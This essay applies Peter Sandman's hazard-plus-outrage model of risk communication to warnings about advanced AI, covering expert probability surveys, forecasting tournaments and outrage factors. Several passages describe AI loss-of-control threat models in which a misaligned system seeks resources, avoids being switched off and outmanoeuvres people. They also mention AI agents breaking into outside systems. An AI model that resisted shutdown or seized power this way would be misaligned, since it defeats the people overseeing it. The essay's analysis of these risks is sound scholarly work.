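# Peter Sandman's hazard-plus-outrage model applied to warnings about AI risk

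## Sandman's model of hazard, outrage and the tasks of risk communication

Risk communication is the study and practice of talking to people about danger, whether to warn them, calm them or help them through an emergency. Peter Sandman, an American consultant who taught at Rutgers University, is best known for the formula Risk = Hazard + Outrage. Hazard is how much harm a risk is likely to do, combining its probability and magnitude. Outrage is how upset the risk makes people. Sandman holds that the two have little to do with each other, and that anyone talking to the public about a danger has to judge both before deciding what to say.

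Sandman's model addresses the kind of problem facing anyone who thinks that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm and that most people are not worried enough about it. But he developed the model through work on waste dumps, chemical plants and radon gas, and he has written little about AI. How well it applies to AI depends on exactly what he claims and how good his evidence is.

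### From a speech to a formula

In *Precaution Advocacy*, an index to his own writings, Sandman says he started in the 1970s by helping environmental groups stir up concern about issues such as recycling and factory emissions. He joined Rutgers in 1977 and founded a research programme on environmental communication there in 1986, according to *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, a profile from the American Industrial Hygiene Association. By then, his work had begun to shift towards helping companies and agencies calm people who were very upset about small hazards. Sandman writes that this work "sent my children to college". He left the university in 1995 to consult full-time.

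Sandman (1993) recalls in *Responding to Community Outrage* that the formula began as a 1985 speech, "Apathy Versus Hysteria", which he used to sort the risks people underestimate from those they overestimate. Two years later he had decided that his audiences cared about a slightly different distinction, between what worries experts and what worries everybody else. He renamed the speech "Hazard Versus Outrage" and had given it about 200 times by 1992. The first printed version was a two-page article, *Risk Communication* (Sandman, 1987), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in the November 1987 issue of EPA Journal. Sandman calls himself a populariser of mostly other people's research.

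His change of clients influenced the literature. The 1993 book, his fullest early statement, is for officials who face an angry public over a small hazard. Sandman warns in the foreword that practically nothing in it will help with public apathy about a serious hazard.

### What the two words cover

In the 1987 article, hazard means the death rate, which specialists call expected annual mortality, and outrage means everything else that people mind about a risk. By 1993 Sandman defined hazard as magnitude multiplied by probability, the standard formula in risk assessment, and applied it to injuries and damaged ecosystems as well as deaths. His usage was still unusual, because most risk managers use "hazard" for a thing, such as a cylinder of toxic gas, and "risk" for the chance that the gas escapes and what happens if it does.

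The meaning of outrage changed more. In 1987 it meant a collection of features, such as whether people chose the risk, whether they control it, and whether the agency in charge is honest with them. In Sandman's later definitions it means people's upset. He admits that the word covers both an agency's misbehaviour and the community's fury about it. Two terms separate these meanings: outrage is the upset, and an outrage factor is any feature of a risk, other than its expected harm, that makes it more or less upsetting. Outrage covers more than anger. Sandman says he developed the concept for a mix of disapproval and fear.

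Sandman proposes redefining "risk" to cover what bothers the public as well as what experts count. He does not use the plus sign in his formula for literal addition, since hazard is measured in units such as deaths per year and outrage, at best, in points on a questionnaire. For readers with technical training he offers R = f(H, O), which means only that risk is some function of hazard and outrage. He never specifies the function, so nobody can use it to calculate a risk.

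AIHA (2024) published a revision of the model that multiplies hazard by outrage instead of adding them, and renames hazard "objective risk" and the result "perceived risk". One advantage of multiplying is that a deadly danger that upsets nobody then has a perceived risk near zero. But the new labels bring back a contrast that Sandman wanted to drop. In 1993 he complained about technical people who treated hazard as the real risk and outrage as the merely subjective one.

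### How weakly harm and concern go together

Sandman bases his case for separating hazard and outrage on the weak correlation between them. In his 1993 book, he reports that if a long list of hazards is ranked by how many people they kill in a year, and again by how much they upset people, the correlation between the rankings is about 0.2. In *Risk = Hazard + Outrage*, a one-page handout, Sandman (1994) gives the same figure for harm that includes illness and damage to ecosystems, and adds that it accounts for "a mere four percent of the variance".

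The 4% is the square of the correlation, 0.2. Suppose that harm and concern are both measured on scales with an average of zero and a variance of one. The best linear prediction of concern is then the correlation, r, times harm, and the variance of that prediction is r². With r = 0.2, the prediction accounts for 4% of the variance in concern, and the other 96% is not linearly related to harm. If a risk is one standard deviation above average in harm, its predicted concern is only a fifth of a standard deviation above average.

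The 0.2 correlation is only a rule of thumb. Sandman deliberately left footnotes out of the book and gives no source for the figure. He does point to *Unfinished Business*, a 1987 EPA report that compared environmental problems by public concern and by their effects on health, ecosystems and society, and he says the correlations were very low. Any such figure also depends on which risks are included. And we can't infer from a weak correlation across many risks whether people fear a particular one, such as advanced AI, too much, too little or in proportion to its danger.

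Sandman thinks the link is so weak because experts respond to hazard and the public responds to outrage. His handout also goes through the usual explanations: the public is stupid, ignorant, or misled by activists and the media, or the public is right and somebody has bought the experts. He thinks each contains some truth but none is sufficient.

The 1987 article compares two hazards. Hazard A kills 50 people a year, all strangers scattered across the country. Hazard B threatens a single neighbourhood of 5,000 people and has a 10% chance of killing them all within ten years. B's expected deaths over the decade are 0.1 × 5,000 = 500, or 50 a year, so a risk assessor rates A and B the same. Sandman thinks people will probably accept A but will certainly not accept B.

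He attributes the difference to how widely the deaths are spread in time and space. A calculation he does not make suggests that people have a decent reason to react differently. Each resident of the neighbourhood threatened by Hazard B faces roughly a 1% chance of death every year. Hazard A, spread across the 240 million or so Americans of 1987, gives each of them a chance of about one in five million. The risk to an individual is therefore nearly fifty thousand times greater under B, although the total is the same. Someone who refuses B and shrugs at A may have understood the probabilities correctly.

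### The map of tasks

If hazard and outrage vary more or less independently, all four combinations will turn up, and Sandman attaches a different job to each.

| | Low outrage | High outrage |
|---|---|---|
| **High hazard** | Precaution advocacy: warning people who are not upset enough about a serious risk ("Watch out!") | Crisis communication: helping people who are rightly upset to cope with a serious risk ("We'll get through this together") |
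| **Low hazard** | No task, until Sandman's additions of 2018 | Outrage management: reassuring people who are too upset about a small risk ("Calm down") |

Sandman calls the middle, where hazard and outrage are both moderate, the "sweet spot." People are interested, the risk is real but not urgent, and there is time for a conversation. He finds communication here easy and writes little about it.

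The same risk can call for different kinds of communication as its hazard and the outrage about it change. Sandman gives the example of infectious disease. Warning people about an outbreak they are ignoring is precaution advocacy, calming them about one they are exaggerating is outrage management, and guiding them through a serious epidemic is crisis communication.

For years Sandman had no task for the bottom left corner, and he joked that there was nothing to say to such people except "Congratulations on your apathy." In 2018 he filled it with three kinds of early work for cases where hazard or outrage is low today but likely to rise. Pre-outrage management means dealing with grievances before anybody is angry, which he thinks is easier than calming people afterwards. Pre-precaution advocacy means warning apathetic people about a hazard that has not yet appeared. He thinks this is so inefficient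 that communicators should usually wait, unless people must take the precaution before the hazard appears, as with insurance, or an accident elsewhere has briefly caught their attention. He is more hopeful about pre-crisis communication, which means warning people of an awful possibility they can easily imagine, so that they prepare for it.

Sandman does not apply that last contrast to AI, but it matters there because much of the harm that people fear from advanced AI lies in the future. In his view, whether early warnings are worth the effort depends on whether the public can picture the harm.

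Sandman (2011) argues in *The Law of Conservation of Outrage* that, outside emergencies, communicators hardly ever change the total amount of outrage people feel, but move it from one object to another. If he is right, a warning about one danger competes for outrage with warnings about every other danger.

Communicators cannot use the map to determine how large a hazard is. Sandman instructs them to begin by asking how high they themselves think it is. He says that honest people often disagree about whether the public needs to be alarmed or reassured, and that he lacks the expertise to settle the matter. A company and its critics can therefore both follow his advice in good faith, with the company practicing outrage management and the critics practicing precaution advocacy on the same people about the same risk.

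### Does outrage make people see more danger?

In a typical controversy, people are outraged and overestimate the hazard. Sandman's boldest claim is that the outrage usually causes the overestimate, rather than the reverse. If the overestimate caused the outrage, the cure would be better facts. Sandman (2013), in *Managing risk familiarity*, traces the effect of one outrage factor, familiarity. Familiarity with a risk lowers outrage, which lowers the perceived risk, and people then take fewer precautions.

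In the 1993 book, Sandman argues from a thought experiment. An expert persuades a calm audience that broccoli is more carcinogenic than dioxin, a notorious industrial pollutant. A second speaker then asks which of the two the EPA should regulate, and the audience still chooses dioxin. Sandman concludes that the mistake about hazard was never the real problem. He may be right, but the result is imagined, and it does not quite support his causal claim. The imagined audience accepted the new facts about hazard, whether or not it was outraged, but did not change its view about policy.

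Most of the research that Sandman popularised cannot settle the question either. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues had people rate long lists of dangers on many qualities, and found that the qualities clustered into two dimensions. One is dread, which goes with catastrophe and lack of control, and the other is unfamiliarity. Revolutions in Communication's *Risk & Justice* describes Slovic's 1987 map as having nuclear weapons on the dreaded side, bicycles on the opposite side, and fireworks and car accidents lower down, among the well-known risks.

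Ratings like these show which qualities go along with perceived risk but not what causes it, as Peter Sandman, Paul Miller, Branden Johnson and Neil Weinstein point out in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993). A list of dangers also cannot capture how an agency behaves towards the people who live next to a hazard. The paper, published in *Risk Analysis*, therefore reports three experiments that used invented news stories.

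In the first, 86 adults in a New Jersey suburb read a story about barrels of chemicals in a town and another about a planned waste incinerator. In some copies, a state official shared information and admitted a small risk, while in others the official held facts back and suggested that residents were silly to worry. Among readers of the barrels story, 85% of those who read about the secretive official said they would feel angry, compared with 43% of the rest. They rated the danger only slightly higher, at 4.59 against 4.18 on a six-point scale, and the difference was not statistically significant. The incinerator story also produced no significant difference in perceived danger. From Sandman's claim, one would expect such a large increase in anger to raise perceived danger more.

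The researchers then made the contrast much starker, added furious or contented residents to the barrels story, and stopped readers from looking back at the text. This time the 156 participants rated the danger at 2.65 in the friendly version and 4.96 in the hostile one. The effect is huge, but outrage may not explain it. In the friendly version the official hands out a list of the chemicals, while in the hostile version he refuses to name them, saying people would not understand. A reader could sensibly infer from his refusal that the barrels are probably worse than he admits, without feeling any strong emotion. The researchers concede in a note that readers may simply have disbelieved him.

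The last experiment, the largest and most careful, had 595 participants and concerned a spill of perchloroethylene, an industrial solvent. The researchers varied outrage, through the official's conduct and the neighbours' reactions, as well as the amount of technical detail and the seriousness of the spill, which was about 100,000 times worse in one version than in the others. Outrage raised an index of perceived risk from 13.42 to 14.18, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but had no significant effect on people's willingness to spend $500 on a water test. Technical detail had no measurable effect. The far worse spill raised ratings of seriousness by less than a third of a standard deviation and did not significantly change people's worry.

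Sandman has summarised this elsewhere as outrage mattering more than a difference of five orders of magnitude in actual seriousness. The paper more cautiously calls the effect of outrage "significant but not overwhelming". Even the ranking of outrage above seriousness is less certain than it sounds, because the comparison for seriousness used roughly half as many readers as the one for outrage, so it could more easily have missed a real effect, and the effects that did appear are of similar size. The readers' near-indifference to the severity of the spill is the more striking result.

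Sandman, Weinstein and Hallman (1998), in *Communications to Reduce Risk Underestimation and Overestimation*, largely corrected the weakness of the barrels experiment. They sent 1,402 homeowners in North and South Carolina a story about radiation in houses, followed by a hypothetical test result for their own home. In the radon story, the source was natural. In the nuclear waste story, builders had illegally used contaminated sand, and the state official inspired distrust. In a third story, the sand was naturally radioactive and nobody was to blame. In every version, an independent university scientist had measured the houses, and readers trusted her about equally across versions.

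| Story and information about the reader's home | Perceived threat (4–23) | Intention to act (4–20) | Anger (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon, cancer risk 40 in 1,000 | 13.88 | 14.74 | 2.31 |
| Nuclear waste, 1 in 100,000 | 12.57 | 14.72 | 3.46 |
| Nuclear waste, 1 in 1,000,000 | 11.99 | 14.38 | 3.42 |
| Nuclear waste, 200 times less than normal background | 10.94 | 12.24 | 2.75 |
| Nuclear waste, 1 in 100,000 with explanatory chart | 10.45 | 12.64 | 2.91 |
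| Natural sand, 1 in 100,000 | 9.76 | 11.82 | 1.92 |

At the same risk of 1 in 100,000, perceived threat was almost three points higher for the nuclear waste story than for the natural sand. People who faced that risk were as ready to spend money or move house as people who faced a radon risk 4,000 times greater. This is Sandman's best evidence that outrage changes how dangerous something seems, and distrust of the person supplying the number does not explain the result.

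The same table contains evidence for the opposite direction, that learning a hazard is small makes people less outraged. When the researchers explained the size of the nuclear waste risk well, by comparing it with normal background radiation or by placing it on a chart beside other risks, perceived threat and anger both fell, even though nothing about the builders or the official had changed.

Outrage does raise perceived hazard, and the effect ranges from trivial to large depending on how provocative the story is. Perceived hazard also affects outrage. Sandman's stronger claim, that outrage usually affects perceived hazard more than the reverse, remains a consultant's judgement because none of these experiments compared the two effects. In all of them, participants spent only a few minutes reading about invented local hazards. The researchers suspect that outrage would matter more in real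 controversies, but they say that no findings support this.

### Judging by feeling and ignoring the odds

Slovic and others have proposed a mechanism that would explain the results. Under what they call the affect heuristic, people judge how risky something is partly by how they feel about it. One sign of this is that people who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, although useful technologies are often dangerous. On this view, outrage is one of the feelings that shape people's judgments of risk. Good news about a hazard can also change the feeling, so the heuristic is consistent with influence in both directions.

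The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a related pattern, probability neglect, in which people react to an outcome that stirs strong emotion and pay little attention to how likely it is. The homeowners in the nuclear waste story behaved much like this, since a tenfold cut in their cancer risk made no significant difference to them. In Sandman's version, outraged people faced with an improbable catastrophe focus on its magnitude and exaggerate the risk, while calm people focus on its low probability and dismiss it. This pattern is relevant to AI, where one side of the argument tends to talk about extinction and the other about how unlikely it is.

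### Values inside the hazard estimate

Sandman's model treats hazard as the factual part of the formula, but Slovic and others object that experts' estimates also contain value judgements. In the example of the doomed neighbourhood, the two hazards are equal if an analyst counts expected deaths, but the neighbourhood's position is tens of thousands of times worse if the analyst compares the highest chance of death that any one person must bear. Both calculations are correct, and choosing between the measures requires a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from mortality data.

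Sandman accepts much of this. He says that experts define risk by what they care about, then call the rest the public's misperception. He gives the rest, which he calls outrage, equal standing with hazard. In *Seven Conclusions about Hazard and Outrage*, Sandman (1991) states that both "are legitimate and important", and in the 1993 book he argues that outrage is as real as hazard and at least as easy to measure. He thinks experts are usually right about hazard and the public is usually right about outrage.

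This reply is generous but answers only part of the objection. It considers the public's values alongside the hazard estimate but leaves the value judgments within the estimate to experts. It also fits poorly with his map. If coercion and unfairness are part of a risk, people who are furious about a small but unfair imposition are responding to something real, and it is odd to call them too upset merely because few of them will die. Sandman's practical advice reduces the conflict, since he tells companies to treat people fairly and honestly, which removes some of the grievance. But that advice does not settle how upset people ought to be while the grievance lasts.

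Sandman is most skeptical of hazard estimates for accidents that have never happened. Assessors "calculate" the frequency of such an accident by multiplying the estimated frequencies of other events that have never happened, which he calls a branch of metaphysics. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe often have the same structure. Anyone who puts AI in the high-hazard half of the map must first defend such an estimate.

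## How large the hazard from advanced AI is thought to be

Sandman's map cannot show how large a hazard is, so anyone placing advanced AI on it needs an estimate from another source.

Researchers could estimate the hazard from radon using observed cases. Epidemiologists followed underground miners who had been heavily exposed to the gas, counted their lung cancers, and worked out how the death rate rose with exposure. They then extrapolated to the lower concentrations found in houses, and later compared the result with studies of people exposed at home. Specialists could dispute the extrapolation, but it was based on recorded deaths.

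Many people who warn about AI catastrophe worry most about loss of control, in which advanced AI systems act against human interests and people cannot stop or correct them. This has never happened, so there is no exposed group to follow and no death rate to calculate. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can get a probability from the frequency of similar events, from a well-tested theory, or from personal judgement. Insurers use frequencies, and astronomers can use theory to predict asteroid strikes. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters of AI catastrophe have only personal judgement to use.

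### What the experts guess

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 5%. The mean answers were much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%.

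The estimates changed with the wording of the question, which should worry anyone who wants to use them. The median doubled from 5% to 10% when the question specified that the catastrophe would happen because humans could not control AI. It should not have risen, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause catastrophe and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent contradicted themselves.

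*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports the results of a 2022 tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions, debated long-term risks. The median AI specialist thought there was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The two groups moved only slightly closer over months of debate, despite prizes for persuading the other side.

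Neither group clearly deserves more trust. People who expect AI to be enormously powerful are more likely to become AI specialists, which may inflate the specialists' estimates. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, and they later underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. Both groups also made their estimates before several years of rapid progress.

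The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-commissioned review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and it gives no consensus probability. This finding is less quotable than a percentage, but it probably describes current knowledge more accurately.

### Why the experts disagree

Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, are the best-known scientists who consider the hazard high. Hinton said in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies are racing to build systems that pursue goals on their own, and that nobody knows how to make sure the goals are the intended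 ones. A system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. People might be unable to stop it if it were also better than them at hacking, persuasion and planning.

For this argument to hold, the machine needs only competence, a badly specified goal and enough access to the world. It does not have to be conscious or hate anyone. The early steps became less hypothetical in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside computer systems, though breaking into a company's servers is far short of defeating humanity.

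LeCun thinks the argument tacitly assumes that machines would have a human motive. Anthony Zador and LeCun (2019) argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* that animals want to survive and dominate because evolution rewarded those that did, and that intelligence alone produces no such drive. On Bengio and Hinton's account, however, a machine would not need an instinct for power, because it would seek power as a means to some other goal. LeCun also argues that engineers will design the goals and the safeguards together and improve both as they go, as they did with aircraft.

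Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) develop that reply in more detail in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it. An AI that can plan a bank robbery does not necessarily have access to a vault. Organisations can limit a system's permissions, monitor what it does, require human approval and keep the means to shut it down, all without first giving it perfect values. They also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, which would leave time to learn.

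On extinction specifically, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, hunting them or altering the environment. AI does none of these at present. It depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so they argue that a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive. That would change only if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making, and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene.

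AI's dependence on human workers is a good argument against sudden extinction but a much weaker one against permanent disempowerment, since a system can need human workers without needing them to be in charge. The checkpoints also help only if people stop at them. Much of the dispute is about whether companies and governments, under pressure to keep up with their rivals, will hand over authority to AI faster than they learn to supervise it. That is partly a question about institutions, so expertise in neural networks does not settle it.

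### What a small change in probability does

In his example of the threatened neighbourhood, Sandman multiplied the number of residents by the chance that all of them would die. The same calculation works for the whole world. The figures below are illustrative, not a forecast. They assume a world population of 8 billion and ignore future generations. Expected deaths per year are 8 billion multiplied by the chance of extinction per decade, divided by ten. For comparison, the World Health Organization's *Global Status Report on Road Safety 2023* puts road deaths at about 1.19 million a year.

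| Assumed chance of extinction per decade | Expected deaths per year | Compared with road deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 800,000 | About two-thirds |
| 1% | 8 million | Nearly 7 times |
| 10% | 80 million | About 67 times |

If AI has a roughly 0.15% chance per decade of killing everyone, its expected death toll equals that of road crashes. If the chance is higher, AI's expected toll is larger.

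The tournament's forecasts fall on either side of this line. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.05% per decade, or 390,000 expected deaths a year, a third of the road toll. The specialists' 3% comes to about 0.39% per decade, or 3.1 million expected deaths a year, more than two and a half times the road toll. Whether AI or road traffic is the larger hazard therefore depends on which group one believes, and no measurement available today could show which is right.

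### An assumption that became an estimate

So much depends on the hazard figure that its source matters. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, an email to the journalist Faye Flam, Sandman (2016) describes how one such figure went wrong. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, had assumed a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year in its modelling so that it could discuss how much weight to give future generations.

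The Global Priorities Project, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, then wrote in a 2016 report that the Stern Review had "suggested" this 0.1% annual chance of extinction. In a full-page pull quote, the report used the stronger word "estimate" and said that, if that estimate was correct, a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. Robinson Meyer built an article in *The Atlantic* around the comparison. If the 0.1% figure is accepted, the comparison follows, because about one person in 9,395, or roughly 0.01%, dies in a crash each year.

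A critic on Tumblr traced the figure to its source. The Global Priorities Project accepted the criticism and published a correction, and *The Atlantic* changed its article. The magazine's note again had the wrong number, giving the chance as .01 instead of .001.

Sandman is forgiving about this, and says people often mistake modelling numbers for risk estimates. He recalls that in 2004 the media reported a hypothetical flu model's output of 2 to 7.4 million deaths as a prediction by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He also thinks the mistake does little damage to the group's main point. People take precautions against car crashes although any one driver is unlikely to die in one, and he argues that it makes sense to do the same for unlikely extinction events, among which he lists an AI takeover. He grants that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of these events,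 but says "we sense it's not trivial".

This is too generous, because "not trivial" covers a wide range of risks. It could mean a chance of 0.1% a year, which is about 1% per decade and gives 8 million expected deaths a year. It could also mean a chance ten times smaller, at which extinction from all causes would account for fewer expected deaths than road accidents. Without the borrowed number, there is still a case for taking precautions, but the headline claim is unsupported.

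### How bad, and how sure

*Crisis Communication I* (2004), a two-page handout for officials by Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard, his wife and colleague, is subtitled "How Bad Is It? How Sure Are You?" The handout does not formally define the difference between the two questions, but the distinction is useful for AI. Extinction is as bad as an outcome can be, but nobody can be sure how likely it is, so a person can answer one question confidently and the other very tentatively.

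Signatures on a public statement about AI risk are poor evidence of how likely the signatories think the outcome is. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it. After newspapers reported that experts were warning of extinction, Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction. He had meant that it belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

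In *Acknowledging Uncertainty*, Sandman (2004) advises communicators to put numbers on their hunches, as long as they make clear that "a hunch doesn't magically turn into valid quantitative data". He notes that "50-50" can mean either that the evidence is evenly divided or that there isn't any. When experts disagree, he recommends reporting everyone's estimates, including those of the communicator's critics. He does not discuss AI there, but anyone following his advice would give both the specialists' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, and say that neither is based on a record of past cases.

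Sandman's advice about uncertainty is harder to apply. He says that greater uncertainty makes precautions more justified, because one cannot be sure that the risk is small. He also tells readers who claim that uncertainty strengthens their case to "pause and reconsider". Both can be right, because uncertainty can strengthen the case for precautions without showing that the catastrophe is likely.

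Suppose someone is 90% confident that AI could never cause extinction, but thinks that if this is wrong, the chance is 10% per decade. The overall chance is then 0.1 × 10%, or 1% per decade, which in a world of 8 billion people means 8 million expected deaths a year. So being fairly sure that extinction is impossible isn't enough to make the hazard small. But this result depends on the 10% per decade, which is also a guess.

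Sandman (2010), in *2010 Guestbook*, also says that a warning should be judged afterwards by what might have happened. Health officials had warned of a severe swine flu pandemic, which turned out to be mild. He therefore thinks they were right to keep warning, but he faults them for not conceding how mild the pandemic had been so far and not explaining that their warnings were about what might come next.

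The standard is fair, but it constrains flu experts more than it does people who warn about AI. Flu experts could point to earlier pandemics that had become more severe over time. There are no past cases of losing control of AI, so people whose warnings turn out to be wrong can always say that what they predicted "might have happened".

### Does a worse outcome need less evidence?

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks that critics who demand strong evidence before taking the AI risk seriously have the burden of proof backwards. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) starts from the safety-engineering rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In symbols that Price does not use, if a loss L deserves attention whenever its expected size exceeds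 a threshold c, it can be ignored only when its probability is below c/L, which falls as L grows.

Price's reason is that wrongly dismissing an AI catastrophe would be a far worse mistake than wrongly investigating one. Emergency rooms likewise accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. He concludes that experts must be very sure they are right before they dismiss the concern, and he criticises the editors of *Nature* for doing so in 2023 without anything like the necessary expertise.

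Commercial aviation has about 100,000 flights a day and, Price assumes, three serious accidents a year. He offers the resulting rate, roughly one accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so the limit could be applied in different ways. If it applies to each year, it allows 800 expected deaths annually in a world of 8 billion. Even the sceptical superforecasters' estimate works out at about one chance in 20,000 per year, some 500 times that limit.

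If a very small probability is enough for a hazard to count, every imaginable hazard counts. Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning with Pascal's wager, which holds that one should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, is infinite, so the calculation settles the question before anyone has looked at the evidence. Schneier, in *Worst-Case Thinking*, makes a related complaint about security policy, that when people cannot tell what is likely to go wrong, they speculate about what could possibly go wrong and act on that. This reasoning can also justify opposite policies, since it's just as easy to imagine a plague that only advanced AI could have stopped.

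Price has two defences. The first is that the death of 8 billion people is a finite loss, so a small enough probability still falls below his bar. This defence weakens if one adds all the people who might ever live, because the loss is then so large that hardly any probability falls below it. The second is that he tells decision-makers to listen to experts, which excludes catastrophes that somebody has merely imagined. AI passes that test because leading scientists in the field are among those warning about it. But other leading scientists disagree, and under his principle the warners get the benefit of the doubt.

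That seems reasonable when deciding whether to investigate, but much less so when deciding what to give up. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on AI extinction is worthwhile, but object to making it a global priority because money, laws and attention are limited. They note that the world spends little on deflecting asteroids, although an impact could be devastating. The example supports their case less than they suppose, because astronomers can use data to estimate how often large asteroids strike, whereas neglecting AI would rest on a judgement that many specialists reject.

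### What "high hazard" can mean

Price's argument shows at most that the hazard from AI is high enough to examine. Putting AI in the top half of Sandman's map requires more than that, and calling the hazard "high" can obscure how much more. In his 2010 guestbook, Sandman reproduces a typical risk matrix, a grid that rates risks by probability and consequence. The matrix rates both a rare catastrophe and a certain but negligible harm as "high". He adds that people who turn numbers into words and back again tend to exaggerate. For example, "once a decade" becomes "unlikely", which then becomes "once a century".

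For advanced AI, "high hazard" can mean an uncertain but defensible judgement, conditional on a stated probability. It can't mean a measured death rate, and it shouldn't be shorthand for a frightening outcome. For example, someone might say that if the chance of extinction is 1% per decade, the expected deaths are nearly seven times those on the roads, and then explain why 1% is reasonable. A critic can dispute the 1% or the reasons for it. Such a figure doesn't settle how strongly people ought to feel, but if a warning omits it, they can't tell whether they are too calm.

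## Which features of advanced AI should upset people

Sandman uses outrage factors to predict whether a hazard will upset people, because the size of the hazard is a poor guide to their reaction. The factors don't show whether people have a good reason to be upset.

Sandman applied the factors to AI only briefly, in his 2016 email about car crashes and extinction, so most of the applications below are not his.

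### Ten outrage factors

People mind a risk less if they chose it, and even less if they can also control it. An airline passenger has chosen to fly but cannot control the plane. An adult who uses a chatbot has chosen to use it and can stop at any time. Nobody can opt out of the risk of humans losing control of AI, because refusing to use AI gives no protection against a system that somebody else has built.

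Natural risks also upset people less than industrial ones. Every AI risk is industrial, so this factor cannot explain why some AI risks upset people more than others, but it does distinguish AI risks from natural ones such as asteroid strikes.

Exotic risks upset people more than familiar ones. For example, Sandman says a child's sleepover is much more dangerous if the friend's parents have a swimming pool than if they have a gun. But parents in liberal suburbs guard against the gun far more carefully, because they are used to pools.

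A risk is memorable when people can easily picture it. The same species of mosquito spreads dengue and Zika, and dengue is the bigger hazard, but Zika caused more outrage in the United States because people had seen photographs of babies born with small heads. Films have shown people murderous machines, but stories about particular victims may raise more concern than either films or statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Stories about identifiable victims raised concern more than statistical ones, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

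People dread some harms, such as cancer, more than others that are just as deadly. The same amount of harm also upsets people more when it strikes many at once than when it is spread over years and places, as in Sandman's example of the threatened neighbourhood.

A risk seems unfair when one group bears it and another collects the benefit. Opponents of data centres make this complaint about financial risk. Alli Finn of the AI Now Institute, which opposes the spread of data centres, predicts in the institute's *Data Centers Are Spreading, So Are Moratoriums* that communities will be "left footing the bill" if AI investment is a bubble and it bursts.

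Finally, people are calmer when they trust the people who tell them about a risk, and when those in charge respond to complaints. Trust and responsiveness depend on how an organisation behaves rather than on the technology, so a company can improve both without reducing the risk.

### Four AI risks compared

The table rates how much each factor should add to outrage about four AI risks. The ratings are editorial judgements, not Sandman's own ratings or survey results. An asterisk marks the two ratings with some support from the evidence in this section.

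| Factor, with the calmer version first | Loss of control | Job loss | Chatbots used by children | Data centre near one's home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or coerced | High: nobody can opt out | High: employers decide | Medium: parents can refuse, but children meet chatbots elsewhere | High: neighbours did not ask for it |
| Natural or industrial | High: companies build the systems | High: companies sell the replacement | High: it is a commercial product | High: it is an industrial building |
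| Familiar or exotic | High: it has never happened | Low: everyone knows what unemployment is | Medium: the product is common, but its effects on children are new | Medium: it looks like a warehouse, but few people know what it does |
| Not memorable or memorable | Medium: films supply pictures, but history does not | Medium: people remember layoffs, but not always their cause | High*: one harmed child makes a vivid story | Medium: it is always in sight, but little happens there |
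| Not dreaded or dreaded | High: it could mean extinction | Medium: people fear poverty, but less than death | High: parents dread harm to a child | Low: noise and power bills annoy more than they terrify |
| Chronic or catastrophic | High: it could strike everyone at once | Low: it would probably spread over years | Low: it harms one child at a time | Low: it is a constant nuisance |
| Controlled by oneself or by others | High: a few companies control the systems | Medium: workers can retrain, but cannot stop the employer | Medium: parents can set limits, which children can evade | Medium*: residents can sometimes block it, but cannot run it |
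| Fair or unfair | Medium: developers keep the profits, but would suffer too | High: owners gain what workers lose | High: the company profits and the child bears the harm | High: neighbours bear the costs of a service for people elsewhere |
| Trustworthy or untrustworthy sources | High: some of those who warn of it are also building it | Medium: forecasts conflict, and many forecasters have something to sell | High: the seller judges its own product's safety | Medium: it depends on what the developer discloses |
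| Responsive or unresponsive process | High: there is no hearing at which to object | Medium: unions and elections give workers some voice | Medium: parents can complain, but the company sets the rules | Medium: councils hold hearings, but may have made up their minds |

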